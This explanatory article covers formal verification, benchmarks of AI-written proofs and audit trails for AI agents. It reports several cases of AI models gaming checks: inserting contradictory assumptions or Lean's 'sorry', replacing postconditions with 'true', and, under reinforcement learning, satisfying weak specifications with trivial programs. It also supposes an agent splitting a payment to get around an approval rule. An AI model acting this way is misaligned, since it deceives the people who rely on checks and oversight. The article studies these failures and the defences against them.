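# Formal verification and audit trails for AI-generated code and agent actions

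## What a correctness proof and an audit trail are

Formal verification uses machine-checked logic to prove that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do. An audit trail is a record of what a system did, complete and protected enough for someone else to rely on it later. Researchers have proved programs correct since the late 1960s, and banks kept audit trails before they had computers. Both practices have drawn renewed attention because AI systems now write a large share of new code and also run commands, change settings and send requests on live systems. People used to check such work by reading it, but there is now too much to read.

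### The review problem

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The figure is Anthropic's own, and it advertises a coding tool that the company sells. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) adds that the number comes from internal records and that Anthropic concedes in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The article also notes that the filing never defines a "contribution", which might be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes.

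Anthropic is an extreme case, but the volume of code is rising elsewhere too. GitHub, the largest host of source code, counted 7.4 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in September 2026, up from 1.4 billion in April, according to its own figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. On most teams, a programmer opens a pull request (a proposed change), and a colleague reads and approves it before it joins the main code.

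*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) takes the closest look at the review step, though at only one firm. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had told them to double their merged pull requests with AI. They reached that target in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated reviewers covered more of the changes than humans did, and human reviewers were increasingly approving changes without comment. The rate at which the company had to undo or repair merged changes stayed flat, which is evidence against a collapse in quality, but that rate includes only the faults that somebody noticed. The company also gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, so its experience is probably not typical.

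Survey evidence supports the same conclusion, though more weakly. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a poll of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra output from AI does little to make up for scarce human work at later stages.

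One response is to have an AI do the reviewing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, since experienced engineers had missed those bugs, but the review would still have missed about two thirds. An AI review is also an opinion that somebody must decide whether to trust, whereas a fairly simple program can check a proof.

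### Tests, fuzzing and proof

A test runs a program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. To conclude anything about other inputs from a passing test, the programmer has to assume that the program treats similar inputs alike, which is usually true in the middle of the range and often false at the edges. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for verified code, notes that AI-generated programs that pass their unit tests can still contain off-by-one errors or update their stored data incorrectly.

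Fuzzing tests code on millions or billions of generated inputs instead of a few hand-picked ones. Many fuzzers mutate earlier inputs that reached new parts of the code, which lets them find cases that no tester would try. Because nobody has written down the right answer for each input, a fuzzer normally checks for crashes or for violations of some general condition. Fuzzing is excellent for finding faults but poor for showing that none remain, because there are usually too many possible inputs to try. A function that takes just two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and testing them all at a billion a second would take roughly 10²² years. If a billion inputs drawn independently at random all pass, we can say with 95% confidence that the function fails on fewer than about three in a billion inputs from the same source. This is reassuring about accidental failures but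 is little use against an attacker, who searches for an input that fails instead of drawing at random.

A correctness proof is based on the program's text and doesn't require running the program. It uses symbols in place of specific values, so it covers every permitted input, including odd cases that nobody thought to test. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that with such proofs, people could skip reviewing AI-generated code and still be sure that it works. Before anyone can prove a program correct, somebody must state in logic what "correct" means.

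### Preconditions, postconditions and Hoare triples

That statement is the specification. For a single piece of code, it normally consists of a precondition, which must hold before the code runs, and a postcondition, which the code then guarantees when it ends. For example, a function that divides one number by another might have the precondition that the divisor is not zero. If a caller breaks the precondition, the guarantee no longer applies and the caller is at fault.

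The standard notation goes back to Tony Hoare, who introduced this style of reasoning in 1969. A Hoare triple has the form

{P} C {Q}

where P is the precondition, C the code and Q the postcondition. It means: if P holds and C runs to its end, then Q holds afterwards. For instance,

{x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1}

is a true triple. Simple rules make it possible to establish such triples without running anything. For an assignment, take the postcondition and put the assigned expression in place of the variable. Here "x ≥ 1" becomes "x + 1 ≥ 1", which is the same as "x ≥ 0", exactly the precondition. For two commands in a row, find a condition R that the first command guarantees and the second one needs.

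Loops are harder, because a loop may run any number of times and no proof can follow every pass separately. The way round this is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. If I is the invariant, B the condition for continuing and C the body of the loop, the rule reads:

from {I and B} C {I}, conclude {I} while B do C {I and not B}.

So one argument about a single, arbitrary pass covers all of them. This is mathematical induction applied to a program.

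### A complete example

The following program finds the largest element of an array a with n elements, numbered from a[0] to a[n−1].

```
m := a[0]
i := 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > m:
        m := a[i]
    i := i + 1
return m
```

The precondition is n ≥ 1: the array is not empty. The postcondition has two halves:

- m is in the array: there is some k with 0 ≤ k < n and m = a[k];
- m is at least every element: for all j with 0 ≤ j < n, m ≥ a[j].

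Both halves of the specification are necessary. Without the requirement that m be in the array, a program could satisfy the specification by always returning the largest number the machine can hold.

The invariant is the postcondition cut down to the part of the array that the loop has already visited, plus a fact about the counter:

- 1 ≤ i ≤ n;
- there is some k with 0 ≤ k < i and m = a[k];
- for all j with 0 ≤ j < i, m ≥ a[j].

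In words, m is the largest of the first i elements. Three obligations now stand between this invariant and a proof.

*The invariant holds at the start.* Before the first pass, i = 1 and m = a[0]. The counter is in range because the precondition requires n ≥ 1. The only element visited so far is a[0], which equals m, so m is among the visited elements and at least as large as all of them.

*Each pass preserves the invariant.* Suppose the invariant holds and i < n, so the loop runs again. If a[i] > m, the program sets m to a[i]. The new m is in the array, and it is larger than the old m, which was at least every earlier element. If a[i] ≤ m, the program leaves m unchanged, and m is at least a[i] as well as every earlier element. In both cases m is the largest of the first i + 1 elements. The program then adds 1 to i, so m is again the largest of the first i elements, and since i was less than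 n, its new value is at most n.

*On exit, the invariant yields the postcondition.* The loop stops when i < n is false, that is, when i ≥ n. The invariant includes i ≤ n, which is essential here because the two inequalities together give i = n. With n in place of i, the invariant is word for word the postcondition.

A Hoare triple only covers runs that end, so a program that loops forever satisfies every triple. To prove termination, one finds a whole number that never falls below zero and shrinks on every pass. Here n − i works because the invariant keeps it at zero or above and each pass lowers it by one. The loop therefore ends after exactly n − 1 passes. Proving both the triple and termination establishes total correctness.

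Two errors in the program would pass a test on the array 3, 9, 2 but make the proof fail. If we change the first line to m := 0, the program still returns 9 for that array. The proof fails at the start because nothing guarantees that 0 is in the array; for −5, −2, −7, the program would return 0. If we instead change the loop condition to i < n − 1, the program also returns 9 for 3, 9, 2. The proof meets the first two obligations but fails on exit, where it can show only that i ≥ n − 1, so the last element may not have been read.

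### Two families of tools

For years, people wrote proofs like this one on paper. The work is tedious and people make mistakes, so in practice a machine checks the proofs. Tools differ in how much of the proof they find automatically.

Dafny, Verus and SPARK send the obligations to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, arrays and similar data can be true. Dafny is a programming language built for verification, Verus checks Rust programs, and SPARK is a restricted form of Ada, a language common in aerospace and rail. The programmer writes the precondition, postcondition and loop invariant in the source file beside the code. The tool turns each obligation into a formula, negates it, and has the solver look for values that make the negation true. For one piece of the preservation step above, the solver would look for numbers m, x and y such that m ≥ y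 (the old maximum was at least some earlier element), x > m (the new element is larger) and y > x (the earlier element exceeds the new one). No such numbers exist, so the solver reports that the negated formula is unsatisfiable, and the obligation holds for every array. When the solver finds values, they describe a case where the argument fails. The solver may also run out of time, since no procedure can decide every formula of this kind, and then the programmer has to supply a stronger invariant or an intermediate step.

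Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are proof assistants. The user writes the proof, usually as a script of commands that split a goal into cases, apply earlier results or call small automatic procedures. A small program called the kernel implements the basic rules of the logic and accepts a theorem only if every step follows from them. In Lean and Rocq, a finished proof is a data object, and the kernel checks it much as a compiler checks that a function returns the type of value it declares. Proof assistants require more work from the user than Dafny does, but they can express almost any mathematics, and the result depends on less software being correct.

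A verified solution may need loop invariants, termination proofs, auxiliary lemmas and tactic scripts (Lean's proof commands) besides the code, according to Zhao and colleagues, who presented the same algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Harder programs also need ghost state, which consists of variables that exist only for the proof, such as the set of nodes a graph search has visited so far.

### Why an untrusted AI may write the proof

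In the array example, the hard part was finding the invariant. Proving each obligation then took a few lines of routine logic. This difference in difficulty grows with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a red-black tree, a data structure that keeps itself balanced by colouring its nodes. Proving that one rotation keeps neighbouring nodes in order is relatively easy. Proving that a full insertion is correct means showing that every path through the tree still has the same number of black nodes, which requires finding a statement about the entire structure that remains true after each intermediate step.

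No general procedure can find a proof of every true statement about programs, but a program can check a finished proof mechanically, step by step. A proof that the checker accepts is equally valid whether it came from an error-prone language model or a professor. Kleppmann concludes that writing proof scripts is among the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. He expects this to sharply reduce the cost of verification; proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct by older methods took 20 person-years.

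The argument is sound as long as the AI cannot change the specification and does not use the features of these languages that let a programmer postpone a proof. Zhao and colleagues caught models inserting a contradictory assumption, from which anything follows, or the Lean keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. A build system can search for both and reject them. Kleppmann's description of the checker as a small program that is itself verified fits the kernels of proof assistants better than it fits the SMT route. An SMT solver is a large, heavily optimised program, and users commonly take its verdict of "unsatisfiable" on trust. An AI can still propose invariants for Dafny without anyone trusting the AI, because a wrong invariant fails the check, but users are then trusting the solver.

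### The trusted base

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. Even the small array program depends on the following.

| Part of the trusted base | What the proof takes for granted | How the array program could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The formula expresses what the user wanted | The user wanted the element furthest from zero |
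| Checker or solver | It accepts only valid arguments | A bug in the solver lets a false formula through |
| Rules for the programming language | The tool's account of each command matches the real language | The array holds floating-point values, one of them the special value "not a number", which is neither larger nor smaller than anything |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source text does | A faulty optimisation drops the last pass of the loop |
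| Runtime and surrounding code | Nothing interferes while the program runs | Another thread changes the array halfway through |
| Hardware model | Processor and memory behave as documented | A memory fault flips a bit in m |

Engineers can shrink the trusted base but not eliminate it. For example, researchers have verified a C compiler, so engineers who use it have to trust the compiler's specification instead of the compiler itself. No tool can remove the program's own specification from the trusted base, because only a person can say whether the formula captures the program's purpose. Kleppmann expects writing specifications to become the main difficulty once machines write the proofs, though he thinks it is far quicker than writing a proof by hand.

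### Agents, logs and provenance

The discussion so far has been about programs, whose text doesn't change while someone reasons about it. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. A tool call is one request from the agent to an outside program, such as a request to run a command or send a payment. An agent's next action depends on what the last tool returned.

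In a case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computer cluster. In about two hours, Claude went through the running jobs, tried one environment setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. Nobody could have written a useful specification of that work in advance beyond "the crashes stop". Someone could have set limits that a program can enforce, such as which machines the agent may touch. For the rest, an engineer can reasonably want to know afterwards which jobs the agent changed, in what order, and whether it changed them back.

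A log is a record that a program writes as it runs. Programmers mostly write logs to help themselves find faults, and leave out what seems unimportant at the time. For example, three new generations of AI models came out during a study by He and colleagues, but the company's usage logs did not record which model a developer was using, so the researchers could not see when anyone had switched.

An audit trail has to meet a higher standard, because its reader was not there and may have reason to doubt the people who were. For a tool call, it must record at least the time, the agent's identity and version, the person or system on whose authority it acted, the exact request, and the response. The agent and its operator must also be unable to alter the entries later without detection. Cryptographic methods can make such tampering visible. Anthropic's 90% figure illustrates the difference. The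 company derived it from internal records that may well be accurate, but an investor has only the company's word for what they contain.

Provenance is a narrower term for evidence of where a piece of code or output came from and what anyone did to it on the way. He and colleagues studied a company that attached a "created-by-ai" label to pull requests. They could not see how the label was attached and thought it might miss some AI help or credit it wrongly, so for their main analysis they dated each developer's use of AI from the tools' own logs. A label is a claim about origin, and it becomes evidence when a record made at the time of production supports it.

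Suppose a firm lets an agent pay invoices but requires a manager's approval for any payment above €500. A proof about the payment program can establish, before the first payment, that the program will obey this rule for every request it receives. An audit trail cannot establish this because it covers only the requests that arrived. A year of entries without a breach amounts to a large collection of passed tests. An audit trail also cannot stop a payment or bring the money back.

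But the proof doesn't show which manager approved a given payment or which invoice the agent was working from. It also doesn't rule out splitting a bill of €900 into two payments of €450, because the rule as written allows that. An audit trail would show both payments going out a minute apart, and an auditor could spot the trick without having thought of it beforehand. Auditors can use records to answer questions that nobody had asked when the system was built, but only about what was recorded. An empty log is evidence that nothing happened only if every action must leave an entry, and one can try to prove that about the payment program.

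What people conclude from a proof or a record can differ from what it establishes. In the data of He and colleagues, an approval without comment is good evidence that a person approved the change, but the data cannot show whether that person had read it.

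## How language models write verified code

A language model rarely writes an acceptable proof on its first try, so researchers connect it to a proof checker and let it correct its mistakes. The model writes a program and its invariants, the checker accepts the file or returns error messages, and the model uses any errors to revise the file. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) named this practice "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where a person describes a program in ordinary language and takes what the model returns.

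### The generate, check and repair loop

Writing verified code starts from a requirement in plain language, such as "return the largest element of the array". Projects differ in whether a person or the model turns that requirement into a specification. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify 37 published algorithms, mostly graph algorithms. The agent drafted the preconditions and postconditions, but a person had to approve them. The team's tools then locked the approved text and every definition it depended on, because weakening a definition weakens the specification even if the specification's own text stays the same.

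Once the specification is fixed, the loop can run. Bursuc and colleagues published theirs as pseudocode, which simplifies to this:

```
prompt := specification + "write the code and the proof"
repeat at most k times:
    answer := model(prompt)
    file := specification with the answer filled in
    if answer has no forbidden constructs and checker accepts file:
        return success
    prompt := file + error messages + "fix this"
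return failure
```

The program that runs the loop pastes the model's answer into a file that already holds the specification, so the model cannot edit what it has to prove. The test for forbidden constructs catches contradictory assumptions and Lean's "sorry". Bursuc and colleagues also searched for postconditions that a model had replaced with "true". They worried too that a model might open a comment in one part of its answer and close it in another, which would comment out the specification in between, but none of the models did this.

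Limits on attempts and time vary a lot. Bursuc and colleagues allowed five attempts for most tasks, and Zhao and colleagues allowed up to 15 rounds of repair. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) allowed 40 official checks and three hours per theorem. If the loop reaches its limit, it reports failure, but the code may still be correct, with only the proof missing.

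### An error and its repair

Here is the array-maximum program in Dafny, as a model might first submit it. The word `requires` marks a precondition and `ensures` a postcondition.

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length >= 1
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && m == a[k]
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> m >= a[j]
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
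    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && m == a[k]
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The code is correct, but Dafny rejects the file because it cannot prove the postcondition in the second `ensures` line at the point where the method returns. The invariant lacks its third part, that m is at least as large as every element already visited.

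An obvious repair is to copy the unproved postcondition into the loop as a further invariant. Dafny then reports a different error: the new invariant may not hold when the loop starts. At that point m is a[0], and a later element could be larger. The model has to restrict the claim to the elements that the loop has already visited:

```
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> m >= a[j]
```

With this line in place, Dafny accepts the file. The executable code stayed the same throughout.

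Some loop invariants describe the work still to do rather than the work already done. One problem that Serbanuta and colleagues tackled was a Rust function that reverses the digits of a 32-bit integer, or returns 0 if the result doesn't fit. Its loop repeatedly takes the last digit off a number `cur` and appends it to a number `res`. Claude Opus 5.5 found the invariant that both numbers are non-negative and that finishing the reversal from the current pair gives the expected answer. For 123, the pairs (`cur`, `res`) are (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321), and finishing from any of them gives 321. The model used three official checks, about two minutes and about 150 lines of Lean. It had no access to the published Verus proof of the same function, which uses essentially the same invariant, though that proof may have been in its training data.

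How much an error message helps depends on the language. Zhao and colleagues classified the errors that Google's Gemini 3 Flash made over 15 rounds. In Dafny, the model fixed most syntax and type errors within a few rounds and spent the remaining rounds on logic errors. In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted to the end, probably because the model had to satisfy the rules of both Rust and Verus. In Lean, it kept citing lemmas that don't exist.

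Whether repairing a failed attempt works better than starting again depends on the model. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 200 programming-contest problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved 10.5% of them with one independent attempt and 20.5% with ten. With repair, its success rate rose from 14.5% after one round to 48.5% after ten. GLM-4.7-Flash, a much weaker model, gained nothing from repair. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that the open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds of repair and did no better than with fresh attempts on the same computing budget.

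Some researchers give the model more feedback than error messages. Wesselink and colleagues had their agent test each proposed invariant on a Python copy of the program before attempting a proof, which rules out false invariants with little effort. The agent also searched for states in which the invariant is true before a pass of the loop but false after it. Because of a weakness in SMT solvers, a file can fail as a whole even though Dafny accepts each proof obligation separately, so the agent had to restructure proofs that were mathematically complete. The largest success was the Hopcroft–Tarjan algorithm, which decides whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two nodes. Many of the verifications took between a few hours and a few days, with a person suggesting changes of strategy.

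Another option is to split a theorem into smaller goals and run the loop on each. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, did this in Lean and raised the success rate on a pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2% without changing the underlying model.

### The checker's verdict as a reward

Developers can also use the proof checker's verdict to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Proof checkers are well suited to scoring because they need no human labels and test exactly the specified property.

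Tan trained open models to write Dafny with a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model makes several attempts at one task, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, for instance 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. The method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive score A and lowers the probability of attempts with a negative one. If two attempts out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, they all score zero and the task contributes nothing to training, which is an obstacle when a model rarely succeeds at first.

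In Tan's first run, the share of attempts that Dafny accepted rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to look for weak specifications and satisfy them without solving the intended problem. For example, if a task is to count the ways to make change for a sum of money, and the postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative, a program that always returns 0 earns the full reward.

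Forbidden constructs would earn the reward too, but they are fairly easy to block. Xie and colleagues ran Verus with an option that rejects unproved lemmas and functions marked as trusted. Blocking them doesn't help with the program that returns 0, because its proof is valid and the fault is in the specification. In ordinary use, such a shortcut is an occasional bad answer, but reinforcement learning makes it more frequent each time it earns a reward, so a few weak specifications in the training set can do a lot of damage.

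Tan removed the underspecified and exploitable tasks and trained again, letting the model see the errors the checker reported and revise its answer. The pass rate on the cleaned tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The final rate is about half that of the earlier run, but it is much better evidence that the model learned to verify programs.

### Three tasks that share a name

Published success rates for "verified code" refer to at least three tasks:

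- **Proof only.** The model receives the specification and a correct program, and adds invariants and lemmas until the checker accepts.
- **Code and proof.** The model receives the specification and writes the rest.
- **All three.** The model receives a description in plain language and writes the specification, the code and the proof.

A model that has to write the code as well as the proof has more to do, but it can choose a program that is easy to prove correct. Bursuc and colleagues let models change the code between attempts for this reason.

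When a model writes its own specification, someone must also check that the specification is right. CLEVER, a set of 161 elementary programming exercises in Lean, requires the model to prove that its specification is logically equivalent to a human-written one. VeriContest, the benchmark of Xie and colleagues, requires such a proof only for preconditions. For most postconditions, a program tests whether the specification accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones, using a median of 2,610 wrong outputs per problem.

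Two of the main results since 2025 use the CLEVER benchmark. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports results on a version translated into an imperative style, with the specifications supplied. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three coding agents on the whole benchmark.

| Source | Task | Setting | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025 | Code and proof | Best single model, mostly five attempts | Dafny 67.5%, Verus 30.9%, Lean 17.9% |
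| Zhao and colleagues, February 2026 | Code and proof | Gemini 3 Flash, 15 repair rounds | Dafny 40.3%, Verus 24.7%, Lean 7.8% |
| *WybeCoder*, March 2026 | Code and proof | Claude 4.5 Opus, 16 agents with 32 turns each | 62.1% |
| Sosso and colleagues, May 2026 | All three | Best agent, CLEVER's own criterion | 59 of 161 |
| Xie and colleagues, May 2026 | Proof only | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 13.8% |
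| Xie and colleagues, May 2026 | All three | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 6.8% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, October 2026 | Proof only | Claude Opus 5.5, up to 40 checks | 100% |

### Why the figures differ so much

These figures are compatible because they come from different tasks, problems, budgets, models and scoring rules. Changing any one of these can move a result by tens of percentage points.

Some published success rates pool the results of several models. The benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues, which was the largest of its kind with 12,504 specifications, is best known for success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These are the shares of tasks that at least one of nine models solved, so they are higher than the single-model figures in the table. The reported rise from 68% to 96% "over the past year" on DafnyBench, a proof-only set of 782 programs, compares one model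 in June 2024 with several models together. The best single model reached 89%, which is still rapid progress. All of these results are now a year old, and the models behind them are several generations out of date.

Zhao and colleagues argue that many easy tasks had inflated the earlier rates. Their benchmark, AlgoVeri, has 77 textbook algorithms, including maximum flow and red-black trees. Each algorithm's specification means the same in Dafny, Verus and Lean, so the gap between the Dafny and Lean success rates is informative. But the benchmark is small, and Gemini's 7.8% in Lean amounts to six problems. With eight repair rounds, GPT-5.3 Codex solved nine problems in Lean and nine in Verus.

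AlgoVeri also has a stricter definition of success. Dafny accepted 55.8% of Gemini's solutions, but the rate fell to 40.3% after a second model read the accepted programs and rejected those that cheated or used a simpler algorithm than the task named. Someone who only needs a correct sorting function might be happy with a simpler algorithm, so the higher figure is closer to the success rate that matters to them.

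Conclusions drawn from the CLEVER benchmark depend on the scoring rule. When CLEVER came out in 2025, the best systems solved one of its 161 problems from start to finish, with ten minutes for each problem. The best agent of Sosso and colleagues solved 59 by the same criterion, though with different time limits. Sosso and colleagues then examined the failures and concluded that 80 of the 161 human-written reference specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed these findings and accepted all of them. The criterion requires a model to prove its specification equivalent to the reference, which is impossible when the model's specification is correct and the reference is not. In other cases, both specifications were reasonable readings of an ambiguous description.

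Sosso and colleagues put end-to-end success as high as 96.2% when they count only the entries with sound premises and accept any valid reading. The agents judged which specifications were valid, and the researchers then inspected the strongest agent's work. The 96.2% is therefore less rigorous than the 59, which relies on machine-checked proofs alone. Still, 59 clearly understates what the agents could do, and CLEVER probably has little use left as a test of elementary exercises.

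VeriContest tests the three tasks separately and together on 1,006 problems from the contest sites LeetCode and Codeforces. With one attempt at each problem, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5%, a correct specification for 57.2% and an accepted proof for 13.8%. Its end-to-end success rate was 6.8%, close to the roughly 7.7% expected if success at each stage were independent (0.975 × 0.572 × 0.138).

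The proof stage has since improved greatly. Serbanuta and colleagues translated a slightly different version of the benchmark, with 1,007 problems, into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours. The researchers work for Asymptotic, which built the verifier they used, so they have an interest in the result. However, Lean's kernel checked every proof, and the agents could not alter the theorem statements.

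Better tools don't explain most of the gain. The team also gave Opus 5.5 the benchmark's original Verus task, without the Lean machinery, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. The model proved 18 of them on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have remembered some of them. Memorization is less of a concern for the Lean run because no Lean proofs of these theorems existed, though a remembered invariant would have helped there too. Among small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of a sample of ten theorems at any setting, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at four of its five settings.

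Serbanuta and colleagues supplied both the specification and the code, and did not attempt the end-to-end task. If every proof succeeded but the other two rates stayed at GPT-5.5's levels, the end-to-end rate would be about 56%, and nearly all of the remaining failures would come from wrong specifications. This fits Kleppmann's expectation that writing the specification would become the main difficulty. Newer models may well write better specifications too, but the proof-only results don't measure that.

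### Fermat's Last Theorem

The best evidence of how much proof a model can now write comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, 129 pages long, in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a project since 2024 to write the proof in Lean, and mathematicians expected the work to take years.

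In August 2026, a team of Claude agents completed a proof in Lean in 11 days, according to Anthropic. The agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. The finished proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which produced about six billion tokens (word fragments).

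The agents used the same loop of writing, checking and repairing, but at this scale they also needed a way to divide the work. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The run succeeded after the team moved it to a platform with a shared graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, which let many agents work in parallel. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that agents usually checked whether a statement was true before trying to prove it, and caught several false ones early. This saved a lot of effort, because a loop trying to prove a false statement would run until it used up its budget.

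According to Anthropic, the agents worked largely on their own, and people occasionally set priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Anyone can check the proof without relying on Anthropic's account, because it is public and can be run through the checker. Buzzard, who reviewed the proof, said it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

A model that can do this cannot necessarily verify every program. In the Fermat case, everyone already agreed on what to prove. Mathlib contained its own statement of the theorem, and a separate program confirmed that the agents had proved that statement and not a convenient variant. The 13 million lines behind the result can be ugly or roundabout without casting doubt on it.

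A new program has no agreed statement of what it should do, so somebody has to write one. This specification may be almost as long as the program. In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines and the median solution has 33. There is usually no independent version to compare the specification with, so a mistake in it can go unnoticed even when the proof is valid. Tan points out that models also have far less verified code than formal mathematics to learn from.

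Mathematics loses part of this advantage when the necessary definitions don't yet exist in the proof assistant. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a recent theorem by Peter Scholze in Lean, in which expert mathematicians needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem.

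## Proving properties of existing and large software

In the tests described so far, the model either wrote the program itself or received a short program with a specification attached. Most software people rely on is older and larger, and has no formal specification. Proving anything about such code used to take experts years, so they did it only for a few kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries. In the second half of 2026, several teams reported completing such proofs with AI agents in weeks or months.

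### What makes existing code harder

The biggest obstacle to proving properties of existing software is usually the lack of a specification. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a December 2026 Anthropic experiment that gives some idea of the effect of lacking one. The researchers took 21 known logic bugs from four projects, including the database SQLite and the compression library zstd, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before the bugs were fixed. A logic bug breaks a rule the program should follow, often without causing a crash.

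The model's informal correctness proofs (arguments that no proof checker verifies) exposed 8 of the 21 bugs when it had to infer the rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. Supplying the rule also raised the number of bugs found through code review by an agent from 11 to 20. Fuzzing with help from the model found no bugs without the rule and one with it. Recent models could recall many of the older bugs from their training, so the absolute figures may be too high. But memory is unlikely to explain the rise from 8 to 21, because the model and the bugs were the same in both conditions.

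Pointers are a separate difficulty. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and two pointers may hold the same one. In the following two commands, `*p` means the memory cell at address p:

```
*p := 1
*q := 2
```

If a program sets `*p` to 1 and then `*q` to 2, `*p` is still 1 at the end only if p and q are different addresses. If they are the same, both values are 2. Hoare's rule for assignment wrongly implies that the second command cannot affect `*p`, because the condition "`*p` = 1" doesn't contain `*q` and so substituting for `*q` leaves it unchanged. We could add the condition p ≠ q, but a program with 100 memory cells would need 4,950 such conditions, one for each pair.

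Separation logic, an extension of Hoare logic, builds these conditions into its notation. The formula p ↦ 1 means that the code owns the cell at address p and that the cell holds 1. P ∗ Q means that P and Q both hold and that they describe separate parts of memory. The central rule, known as the frame rule, is:

from {P} C {Q}, conclude {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

provided that C assigns to no variable that R mentions. If we start from p ↦ a ∗ q ↦ b, the first command changes only the left part and the second only the right, so we end with p ↦ 1 ∗ q ↦ 2. A proof about one function can therefore ignore all the memory that the function doesn't own.

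Real programs also depend on the operating system, from which they request memory and files through system calls. A request for memory can fail, and a read can return fewer bytes than the program asked for. A proof needs a model of every such call, and the proof does not cover any possible result that the model leaves out.

### Source code or machine code

A team also has to choose which version of the program to reason about. The easiest option is a simplified model. According to category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the developers of the Monad blockchain started proving a property of its balance checks in Rocq when they had only a design document, and found a design bug within a few weeks. That proof did not cover any actual code, so the team later proved that the C++ function for these checks is equivalent to the model.

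The next option is to verify the source code, which keeps the names, types and loops that make a proof manageable. One proof can cover every processor the program is compiled for, but the compiler and linker must still be trusted. In C, the proof must also rule out undefined behaviour, meaning operations whose result the language standard doesn't define. Compilers may assume that these operations never happen, and they sometimes produce surprising code when one does.

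Source-level proofs often begin with a translation into the proof assistant's language. In an Ethereum Foundation project, for example, researchers used existing tools to translate production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean. AI provers then wrote the proofs and Lean's kernel checked them, though the kernel cannot detect mistakes in the translation.

The third option is the compiled machine code. At this level, a loop is a jump to an earlier address and an array is a range of memory, but the compiler is no longer part of the trusted base because the proof is about its output. Each proof covers only one binary, and compiling the same source for another processor or with a newer compiler generally produces a different binary that needs its own proof.

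### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the machine code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies security risks, did the work with Theorem, a formal verification company. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for continuously fuzzing open-source software.

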